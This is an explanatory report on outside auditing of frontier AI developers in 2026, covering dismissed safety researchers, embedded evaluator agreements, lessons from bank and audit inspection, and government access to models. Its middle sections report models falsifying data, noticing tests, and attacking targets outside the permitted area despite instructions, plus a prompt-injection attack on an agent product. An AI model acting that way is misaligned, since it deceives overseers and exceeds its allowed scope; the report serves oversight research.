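Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigators, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face case.

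Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their warning that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

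OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that the researchers' letter did not mention. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three what this breach was.

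The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what its investigation found, and METR declined to comment. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it.

The effect on auditing may not depend much on the answer. An embedded evaluator relies on employees to tell her things she didn't know to ask about. An engineer who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job will probably check with a lawyer first, or say nothing. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would help and also protect the company from real leaks.

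The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That doesn't seem to have happened, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks after the three went public.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of each:

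| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
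| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |

Depending on the project, evaluators on site can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. This lets them learn much of what they couldn't by querying a model, including about training runs in progress.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

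Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

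OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to more people and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary agreements but agrees that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

The approved list is probably the most damaging restriction. The strongest reason to have an evaluator on site is that a worried employee can find her. An employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem is unlikely to want a company representative present. Access to Slack would be harder to grant, since the messages also contain private matters and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could start with the channels where staff discuss the models under review.

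### Software access and presence compared

| | Software access | Presence at the company |
|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | How a connected model answers, and sometimes its internal workings | Training in progress, internal models, logs, disagreements and daily practice, where the terms allow |
| Who controls it | The developer, through keys, prices and usage limits | The developer, through escorts, devices, approved contacts and the data it hands over |
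| Cost | About $200 in fees for 30,000 short answers at GPT-4.1 prices, plus the time to read them | Months of skilled work: Apollo Research's pilot amounts to two person-years |
| How many auditors at once | Thousands with ordinary accounts | A few teams |
| Risk to independence | Low for an unknown customer, higher for testers with special access | High, because the developer decides who comes back and can often redact what they write |

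The main limit on the number of auditors is the time they take from the company's staff. If each embedded evaluator needs four hours of an employee's time a week, a team of six needs 24 hours. Ten such teams would occupy six full-time employees, which a large developer could manage, but a thousand teams would occupy 600.

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible auditing systems. At one end are a few embedded evaluators with deep access, and at the other are many outside auditors with less access but more independence. A mixture could work better than either extreme, because insiders can find out what outsiders should test. For example, now that the Hugging Face report is public, anyone with an API account can give a released model an impossible task and a way to contact other agents, then see what it does. This works only if insiders are free to publish enough detail for others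 to repeat the test.

### How much assurance each kind of audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
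| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

They treat continuing access as a separate principle for frontier audits in general. Auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. Things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, need a deep assessment from time to time. A major release or a serious incident should prompt a new review, and software should continuously monitor the API for changes in behavior.

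The need for continuing access probably grows with each level. An AAL-1 audit can be a single engagement, much of it remote, as long as everyone treats the result as out of date once the model changes. AAL-2 covers how a whole company works, so the auditor would have to return regularly or stay. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, one visit would almost certainly not be enough, because a company could change its practices the day after the auditor left. She wouldn't have to be on site all year, though. If the company's computers kept logs that nobody could alter unnoticed, she could check many of them remotely.

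Embedding evaluators is not enough to take an audit to the top level. The Hugging Face investigators worked in OpenAI's offices and still needed a statistical check to discover that they had less than a third of the relevant activity. The check worked because they could compare the transcripts with the message board. If OpenAI had wanted to deceive them, it could have removed messages from the board as well.

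## What inspection in banking, accounting and medicines shows about distance

AI auditing is too new for anyone to have measured how much an auditor loses by working remotely. Banking, accounting and medicines have been inspected for longer, and their inspectors have at various times been too far away, too few, or barred by law. These problems need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because in each case no inspector visits.

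### The savings banks that lost their supervisors

In the early 1980s, American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, mostly made home loans. Supervisors from twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks visited them, judged their loans and managers, and pressed their boards to correct problems. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division quit. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and each became responsible for nearly 250 thrifts. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally had no more than three.

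Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because it cut supervision for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' condition. They compared how the district's thrifts changed after the move with how thrifts elsewhere changed over the same period. They used only federally chartered thrifts, which followed nearly identical rules everywhere, so a change in regulation couldn't explain the difference.

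The share of assets in risky property investments, such as loans to developers, rose by about 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points after adjusting for local economies and the thrifts' finances. The gap had grown to more than 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts' average net worth in those years was only about 3.5% of assets. A thrift with average net worth and an extra 7% of its assets in these investments would lose a fifth of its net worth if it lost a tenth of that extra amount.

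The capital ratios that the thrifts reported, a standard measure of a bank's safety, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points compared with thrifts elsewhere. But the rise came from accounting devices, such as counting goodwill and deferred losses as capital. Without these, the ratio fell by about one point, so a supervisor who read only the headline figure would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

Oil prices don't seem to explain the results. Thrifts in Arkansas took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, though neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no similar change. In early 1986, the other eleven districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection drive, and the increase in risk stopped. Using a method they call naive, Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse led to about 24 extra failures and cost the deposit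 insurance fund $5.4 billion.

Dallas was easier to reach than Little Rock, and an official survey before the move named better accessibility as its only main advantage. The rise in risk therefore doesn't prove that supervisors should be close to the banks they watch. The law hadn't changed, but the district had lost its staff, and the people who stopped the rise came from other parts of the country and knew little about the local thrifts. The effect might be smaller in calmer times, because Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of these investments.

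### When the nearest office closes

*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2024) comes closer to measuring distance itself. Three federal agencies supervise American banks, so two banks in the same county may answer to different offices. When one office closed, a more distant one took over its banks, while neighbouring banks under other offices kept the same supervisors. The paper compares the two groups after closures between 2002 and 2013. It covers community banks, which are small local lenders whose examiners travel to them.

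Banks that lost their nearby office increased their lending by 6% to 10%, mostly in riskier categories such as commercial property. A standard measure of overall risk worsened by 19% to 32% of its average. The banks also set aside less money for bad loans, did so later, and paid more to shareholders. Those affected before the 2008–09 financial crisis were more likely to fail during it. Banks became riskier the further away their new office was.

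*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found much the same after one of the three agencies closed field offices. The affected banks paid out cash, borrowed more heavily and lent more than similar banks in the same place. An earlier summary of the work, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), reports stronger effects where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. The two studies support each other, but they aren't fully independent because both include closures by the same agency.

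The agencies may also have lost people who knew the banks when offices closed. The link with distance suggests that this loss wasn't the only problem, but it could have been, since staff are probably more likely to quit when the new office is far away, as they did in Little Rock.

These studies also tested the main argument for keeping supervisors at a distance, which is that people who work closely with a bank may start to take its side. Economists call this capture. Banks became riskier when their supervisors moved away, so the benefits of being nearby seem to have outweighed capture on average.

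### Audit files that inspectors could not see

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, works in more than 50 jurisdictions. Distance was never its main obstacle, but Chinese authorities had always obstructed its inspections of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB couldn't fully inspect for three years in a row. It later cut this to two. China signed an agreement in August 2022. A fact sheet from the PCAOB (2022) sets out three conditions for complete access:

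1. The PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine.
2. Its inspectors see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and can keep what they need.
3. They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing whether China would keep to these terms. They inspected four audits at KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four at PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the PwC ones. In each of these seven audits, its staff believed that the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

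The figure of seven in eight is weak evidence about Chinese auditing as a whole. The PCAOB chose audits partly for their risk, and deliberately included state-owned companies and others that China had treated as sensitive. The sample was also small. The PCAOB inspected four audits at KPMG Huazhen, which was the main auditor for 30 clients under the PCAOB's remit and worked on the audits of another 77. The PCAOB said that the results resembled those of other first inspections around the world. Its long exclusion from China may have left ordinary faults uncorrected, but these results can't show that the exclusion made Chinese audits worse than other uninspected audits.

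Comparisons across countries give better evidence that access matters. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found higher-quality audits at foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect than at firms whose governments prohibited inspection, though those countries may differ in other ways. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) looked at audit clients not listed in the United States, across 55 countries, and found that a first inspection improved their auditors' work more than the threat of one did.

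The inspectors examined KPMG Huazhen's files in Hong Kong. According to the South China Morning Post, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. The inspectors could find serious faults away from the firm's mainland offices because an audit leaves a written record, but they needed the right to choose the files and read them in full.

That right still depends on Chinese cooperation. In February 2026, the chair of the US securities regulator said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, 2026). In October, the PCAOB's chairman watched inspections in Shanghai during a four-day trip (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026).

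### Drug factories on video

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspectors and legal powers in 2020, but the pandemic stopped most of the inspectors from travelling. The agency relied instead on inspections by foreign regulators, tests of drug samples, and company records. A 2012 law lets it demand those records before a visit or in place of one. In 2021 it added "remote interactive evaluations", which companies could decline. In these, factory staff carry a camera through the plant, share their screens and answer questions.

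In March 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the FDA's alternatives to its own inspections. It reported that the FDA accepted inspections by certain European regulators as equivalent, and considered records and samples useful but not equivalent. The FDA had made only three foreign inspections between the pause in March 2020 and the start of October, and left more than 1,000 planned inspections undone that fiscal year. In 2025, the FDA issued final guidance that keeps remote assessments as a tool alongside inspections.

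It makes sense that a European inspection could replace an American one when a box of records couldn't, because the European inspector is in the factory. She can open a door that nobody mentioned, while a camera shows only what the person holding it chooses to film. A company that invents its test results can also send a full set of invented records.

This evidence is weaker than the bank studies. The pandemic stopped visits almost everywhere at once and disrupted the factories too, so there is no obvious comparison group. The FDA's view that records can't replace a visit is an expert judgement, not a measured effect on the quality of drugs.

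### What carries over to AI

The cases differ in which part of inspection failed:

| Case | Distance | Staff | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts, 1983–86 | Dallas was easier to reach | Two field supervisors left | Unchanged |
| Community banks, 2002–13 | Supervisors moved further away | Some may have left | Unchanged |
| Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms, before the 2022 agreement | Not the main obstacle | Available | Blocked |
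| Foreign drug factories, 2020 | Most visits stopped | Available | Power to demand records remained |

None of these cases suggests that testing an AI model remotely gives worse results. A bank examiner may need to see the borrowers and property that loans depend on, and a factory can make a bad batch the day after a laboratory tests a good one. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so an auditor with the right model and deep enough access loses almost nothing by testing it over a network.

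A developer's conduct is much more like a bank's. Its managers decide how much risk to take and how to describe it to outsiders, and commercial pressure pushes them towards the limit. The thrifts' capital ratios are a warning about relying on developers' own reports. Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring covers 95% of its agents' work, up from 90%. An auditor who saw only the percentage couldn't tell whether the developer had extended the monitoring or stopped counting some of the work.

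But distance should be easier to fix in AI than in banking. Community banks are spread across the country, while one office near San Francisco could put supervisors close to four of the leading developers. Hiring enough supervisors would be harder, and the thrift case suggests that a nearby office is of little use without them. The thrifts went about two years with hardly any supervision, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models.

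Foreign auditors wouldn't each need an office in the AI developer's country. The FDA's reliance on European inspectors suggests that a regulator can use another's inspection if it trusts the inspectors and can read their findings. Smaller countries could get some of the benefit of on-site work without sending their own staff, but they would depend on whichever governments or companies did the inspecting.

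The reassuring result about capture is harder to apply to evaluators embedded in AI companies. Bank supervisors are public employees with legal powers, and a bank can't refuse to have them back. Part of the benefit of having them nearby came from their ability to make banks set aside money for bad loans and limit payments to shareholders. An embedded evaluator has none of these powers and depends on the company's goodwill, so capture may be a bigger danger for her.

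The PCAOB's three conditions would be a useful test for access to AI developers, and recent arrangements at OpenAI fall short of each. OpenAI selected the first transcripts for the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's summer pilot confined evaluators' devices to the building, and Apollo Research's team can speak freely only with approved employees. Meeting the conditions would require either a very willing company or a government that could withhold something from it, as the United States could withhold access to its stock exchanges.

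The PCAOB also has a settled answer to the dispute over who controls an evaluator's findings. It publishes serious deficiencies in individual audits but initially withholds its criticisms of a firm's quality controls. Those become public too if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within a year. An AI developer could accept a similar deadline for faults that would be dangerous to reveal immediately, as long as someone other than the developer decided whether they had been fixed.

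## Who is let in: developers' choices and government restrictions

Unlike audit firms, which the PCAOB selects for inspection, AI developers mostly choose who inspects them, though in 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. An outsider can get access to a closed model by buying an ordinary account, accepting a developer's invitation to test, or working for a government body that has an agreement with the developer.

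### Ordinary accounts and approved customers

An API can be used from anywhere with an internet connection, but developers restrict access by country. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries and territories where people may buy access, and in 2025 neither list included mainland China or Russia. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone must show a government ID from a country on OpenAI's list on the organisation's behalf. That September, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from places it doesn't serve. These conditions exclude a researcher in Moscow but not one in Nairobi.

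Customers who pass these checks still don't get access to every version of a model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's plan to offer a configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, at launch, only to Daybreak Red, a small group that OpenAI approves separately. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws. An auditor with an ordinary account can check how well the public safeguards hold, but can't easily measure what either model could do without them.

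The US government has also influenced who gets access first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company initially released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request, and told the government who they were. OpenAI planned to make the models generally available within weeks, but until then nobody could test them from an ordinary account.

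### The testers OpenAI names

Developers usually credit outside testers in a system card, the safety report that comes out with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names three for its tests of robustness, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz lists four that tested biological or cyber abilities. UK AISI appears both times, which makes six organisations:

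| Tester | Country | Model | Access described |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Versions without cyber safeguards; raw reasoning for GPT-6 Astra |
| Apollo Research | UK | GPT-6 Astra | A near-final version for three days, with visible reasoning for two |
| Gray Swan | US | GPT-6 Astra | A version with safeguards on |
| SecureBio | US | GPT-6.2 Astra | None |
| Irregular | Israel | GPT-6.2 Astra | None |
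| Sequitur Research | Not given | GPT-6.2 Astra | None |

Two of the six organisations are British, at least two are American and one is Israeli. AISI is the only public body. With so few organisations, one more invitation would change these proportions a lot. The figures also cover only one developer and some of its tests.

Other developers have used some of these testers. AISI and Apollo Research had early access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. AVERI, MLCommons and Singapore's institute took part in Google's double-blind trial. Companies don't always say who has access. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it did not name 40 of them.

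An invitation doesn't guarantee enough time or information. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. In one of its tests, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. It had never had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare GPT-6 Astra's awareness with that of GPT-5.5 instead.

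AISI's work on the same model shows why it matters who gets access, because it found attacks that OpenAI's own test had not. OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra very hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. The model never attacked that target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting. In the AISI simulation mentioned earlier, previous attempts at a task had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of that simulation. This fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

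The model often detected signs that it was in a simulation, so its real-world rate is unknown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives a higher figure from AISI's own report, in which the model completed an attack in 29.2% of runs. The two figures presumably come from different sets of runs. Either way, an outside tester found a failure that OpenAI's test had missed. AISI tested without the cyber filters, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, so someone with an ordinary account would have struggled to find the failure.

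### Agreements with governments

AISI gets this kind of access through a voluntary agreement. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first to sign one with AISI and with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, probably helped CAISI find two new security flaws in it. CAISI found the flaws in the released version, which anyone could buy, but it had seen the product before release and learned how OpenAI had built it. CAISI's team first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws, then got past those protections by also feeding the agent hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

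Neither side has to keep such an agreement going. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI depends on the developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. In 2026, permission changed repeatedly:

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | AISI tested Mythos Preview, while Germany's cyber agency could not | Anthropic | Both governments, on the record |
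| 11 May | The European Commission confirmed OpenAI's offer of a cyber model | OpenAI | The Commission and OpenAI, on the record |
| June | Foreigners lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a time | US government | Anthropic's public suspension of the models |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Anthropic | Press reports, which the UK government did not deny |
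| 10 September | The Commission confirmed that the EU's cyber agency was testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after the US eased its limits | The Commission, on the record |
| 24 September | News broke that the White House wanted new models kept from AISI until US review | US government | Unnamed sources |
| 11–12 October | The White House dropped the request | US government | A UK minister, on the record |
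| December | AISI reported on GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | AISI's own report |

### Britain gets in and the EU waits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and limited access to it because it thought the model's skill at finding security flaws could lead to large-scale attacks. Twelve American technology companies were the core members of Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that AISI published its own assessment the following week. AISI found a significant improvement over earlier models but couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

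Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it hadn't been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, didn't say whether it had access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that it had talked to Anthropic but had not got access. Anthropic didn't attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

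OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs its work with governments. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the offer on 11 May. Some press reports said that OpenAI had already shared the model, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that the Commission hadn't yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its digital department would receive it. Regnier said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but he avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested Mythos.

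OpenAI had a commercial reason to make a generous offer, since its rival was in a public dispute with the EU, a market of some 450 million people. The offer was still useful to the EU, but regulators can't count on a rival always having a reason to make one.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. This began months of negotiation over the type and extent of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Despite its headline, Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that on 2 June the Commission welcomed only "potential future access". Anthropic had reportedly told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission.

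### The June order

Later in June, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 succeeded the April preview, and Fable 5 was a similar model with extra safeguards for the general public. Another Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV Profit, says the order blocked the release of the models to foreign nationals.

The government's stated concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to earlier coverage linked from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic complied but called the problem a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic suspended the models for all users, including Americans. It may have had little choice, because an API key identifies an account but not the nationality of the person using it, and most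 large American companies employ foreigners.

Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported on 19 June that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, had kept access to the April preview despite the order. ENISA was cut off, but it was still negotiating with Anthropic, so it probably lost the prospect of access rather than a working account.

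The government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more access to its models before release. Foreign institutions, including those of US allies, still didn't know whether they could use Mythos.

### Britain loses early access and regains it

AISI was the next to lose access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, though similar American organisations had received it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Anthropic gave no public reason and, according to Bloomberg, gave AISI none either. The Cabinet Office didn't deny the report. It said AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

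On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

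The requested delay could leave AISI with little or no time to test a model before release. If US officials finish their review the day before a launch, AISI gets one day. Once the model is on sale, AISI can buy an account like anyone else, but it can no longer warn the developer about a fault before customers encounter it. It would also need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards.

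On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed in a speech the next day that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

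Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". It lasted at least until the next big release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card includes AISI's cyber results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested the model without the public version's guardrails. AISI had therefore regained both early and deep access, at least from OpenAI.

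### What the EU can test now

After months of EU negotiations, ENISA got its first confirmed access to Mythos in September, about five months after AISI. Regnier said on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was also testing GPT-6 Astra. But the Commission confirmed that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier.

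The latest public information leaves several questions open, such as whether ENISA can see the model's raw reasoning, whether it can turn off the safeguards, and whether it will get future models before release. The confirmed access is also for a cybersecurity agency, whose experts in software flaws may not be the right people to test whether a model deceives its users or helps with biological weapons.

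For part of September, AISI and ENISA could both test GPT-6 Astra, and neither had access to Mythos 5.1. Britain's advantage was mainly that it got models earlier and its evaluators could do more with them.

### The reasons for keeping people out

Anthropic has explained why it restricted Mythos, but not why it chose AISI over European bodies. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, with as little bureaucracy and risk of leaks as possible. In his view, AISI had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was an "unknown quantity".

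AISI did have a record of testing models. By April it had tested at least 16, three of them before launch, while the AI Office had been struggling to fill senior posts. A developer with a dangerous model and little time would naturally go to the people it already knew. But an institute can't build a record of testing unreleased models until a developer gives it access to one. It can show that its staff are competent by testing open-weight models and products already on sale, though it is harder to show in advance that it can keep a secret.

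Leaks are also a serious concern, but they are a better argument for keeping the Glasswing group small than for excluding regulators from it. When Politico asked what precautions the Commission would take with a model like Mythos, Regnier gave no specifics. But the group already had 52 members. If each had a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. Adding ENISA would raise that by about 0.6 percentage points. The increase could be larger, because a government agency may attract more determined attackers than the average company.

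The US government opposed wider access to Mythos in the spring on security grounds, and Mint reports that it was also said to want to preserve America's lead in AI. A government can reasonably want to know which flaws a new model finds in its own networks before a foreign agency does. In September, the unnamed official gave a simpler explanation based on the developers being American, and did not mention AISI's security or competence.

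AISI's record could explain why it got Mythos in April, but not why it did not get Mythos 5.1, when it had the same record plus more tests. Poor security is also an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI had just trusted AISI with GPT-6 Astra. UK officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Such a shift would fit the September events, but without a statement from Anthropic, this is a guess about its motives.

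Developers sometimes use testers despite security concerns. ITPro has named Irregular as the source of misconfigured tests behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still used the firm to test GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reasons, such as Irregular fixing the problem quickly, but its choice shows that a developer that wants a tester's help can choose to manage the tester's security failings.

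### What the people shut out replied

Members of the European Parliament mainly cited sovereignty. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin said the EU must have access to Mythos on equal terms and couldn't claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. Sandro Gozi argued instead that Europe shouldn't depend on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses. Ending that dependence would take much longer than getting access to Mythos, because European developers are well behind American ones.

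The more practical complaint was that European banks without Mythos were less able to defend themselves. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned that European banks rely on old software and that a flaw in one bank's software could cause failures elsewhere. Large American banks already had Mythos and could look for such flaws in their own systems, while a European bank without it would depend on someone else finding them before an attacker used them.

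Hans de Vries, formerly on ENISA's management board, was less alarmed. He told the Parliament that companies were already fixing their software with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday". He may be right about ordinary flaws, but regulators can't learn what a new model can do from fixes made with an older one. His point therefore addresses the complaint about defence better than the one about oversight.

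Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected to companies making these decisions and wanted governments or third parties to have a way to examine the technology. Osborne said much the same on OpenAI's behalf, at a time when that position benefited the company. Laura Caroli, who worked on the EU AI Act, said the EU was in a weak position legally because Anthropic hadn't put Mythos on the European market. The Commission expected the AI Office's new enforcement powers, due in August, to help.

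### Asia, Africa and Latin America

The public dispute in 2026 was mostly about Britain and the EU, which at least had officials in regular contact with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, but much less is known about what those bodies can test. Singapore's institute is the clearest case in Asia, but its trial with Google gave it only black-box access to a small model.

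Kenya belongs to the international network of such institutes that governments launched in 2024, but membership doesn't oblige any company to share a model. No institute in Africa or Latin America is among the named testers of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra listed above. Researchers there can still use ordinary accounts, as the Cameroon team did, and open-weight models. An institute could have an unannounced private arrangement with a developer, but any such arrangement has had little visible effect on what developers publish.

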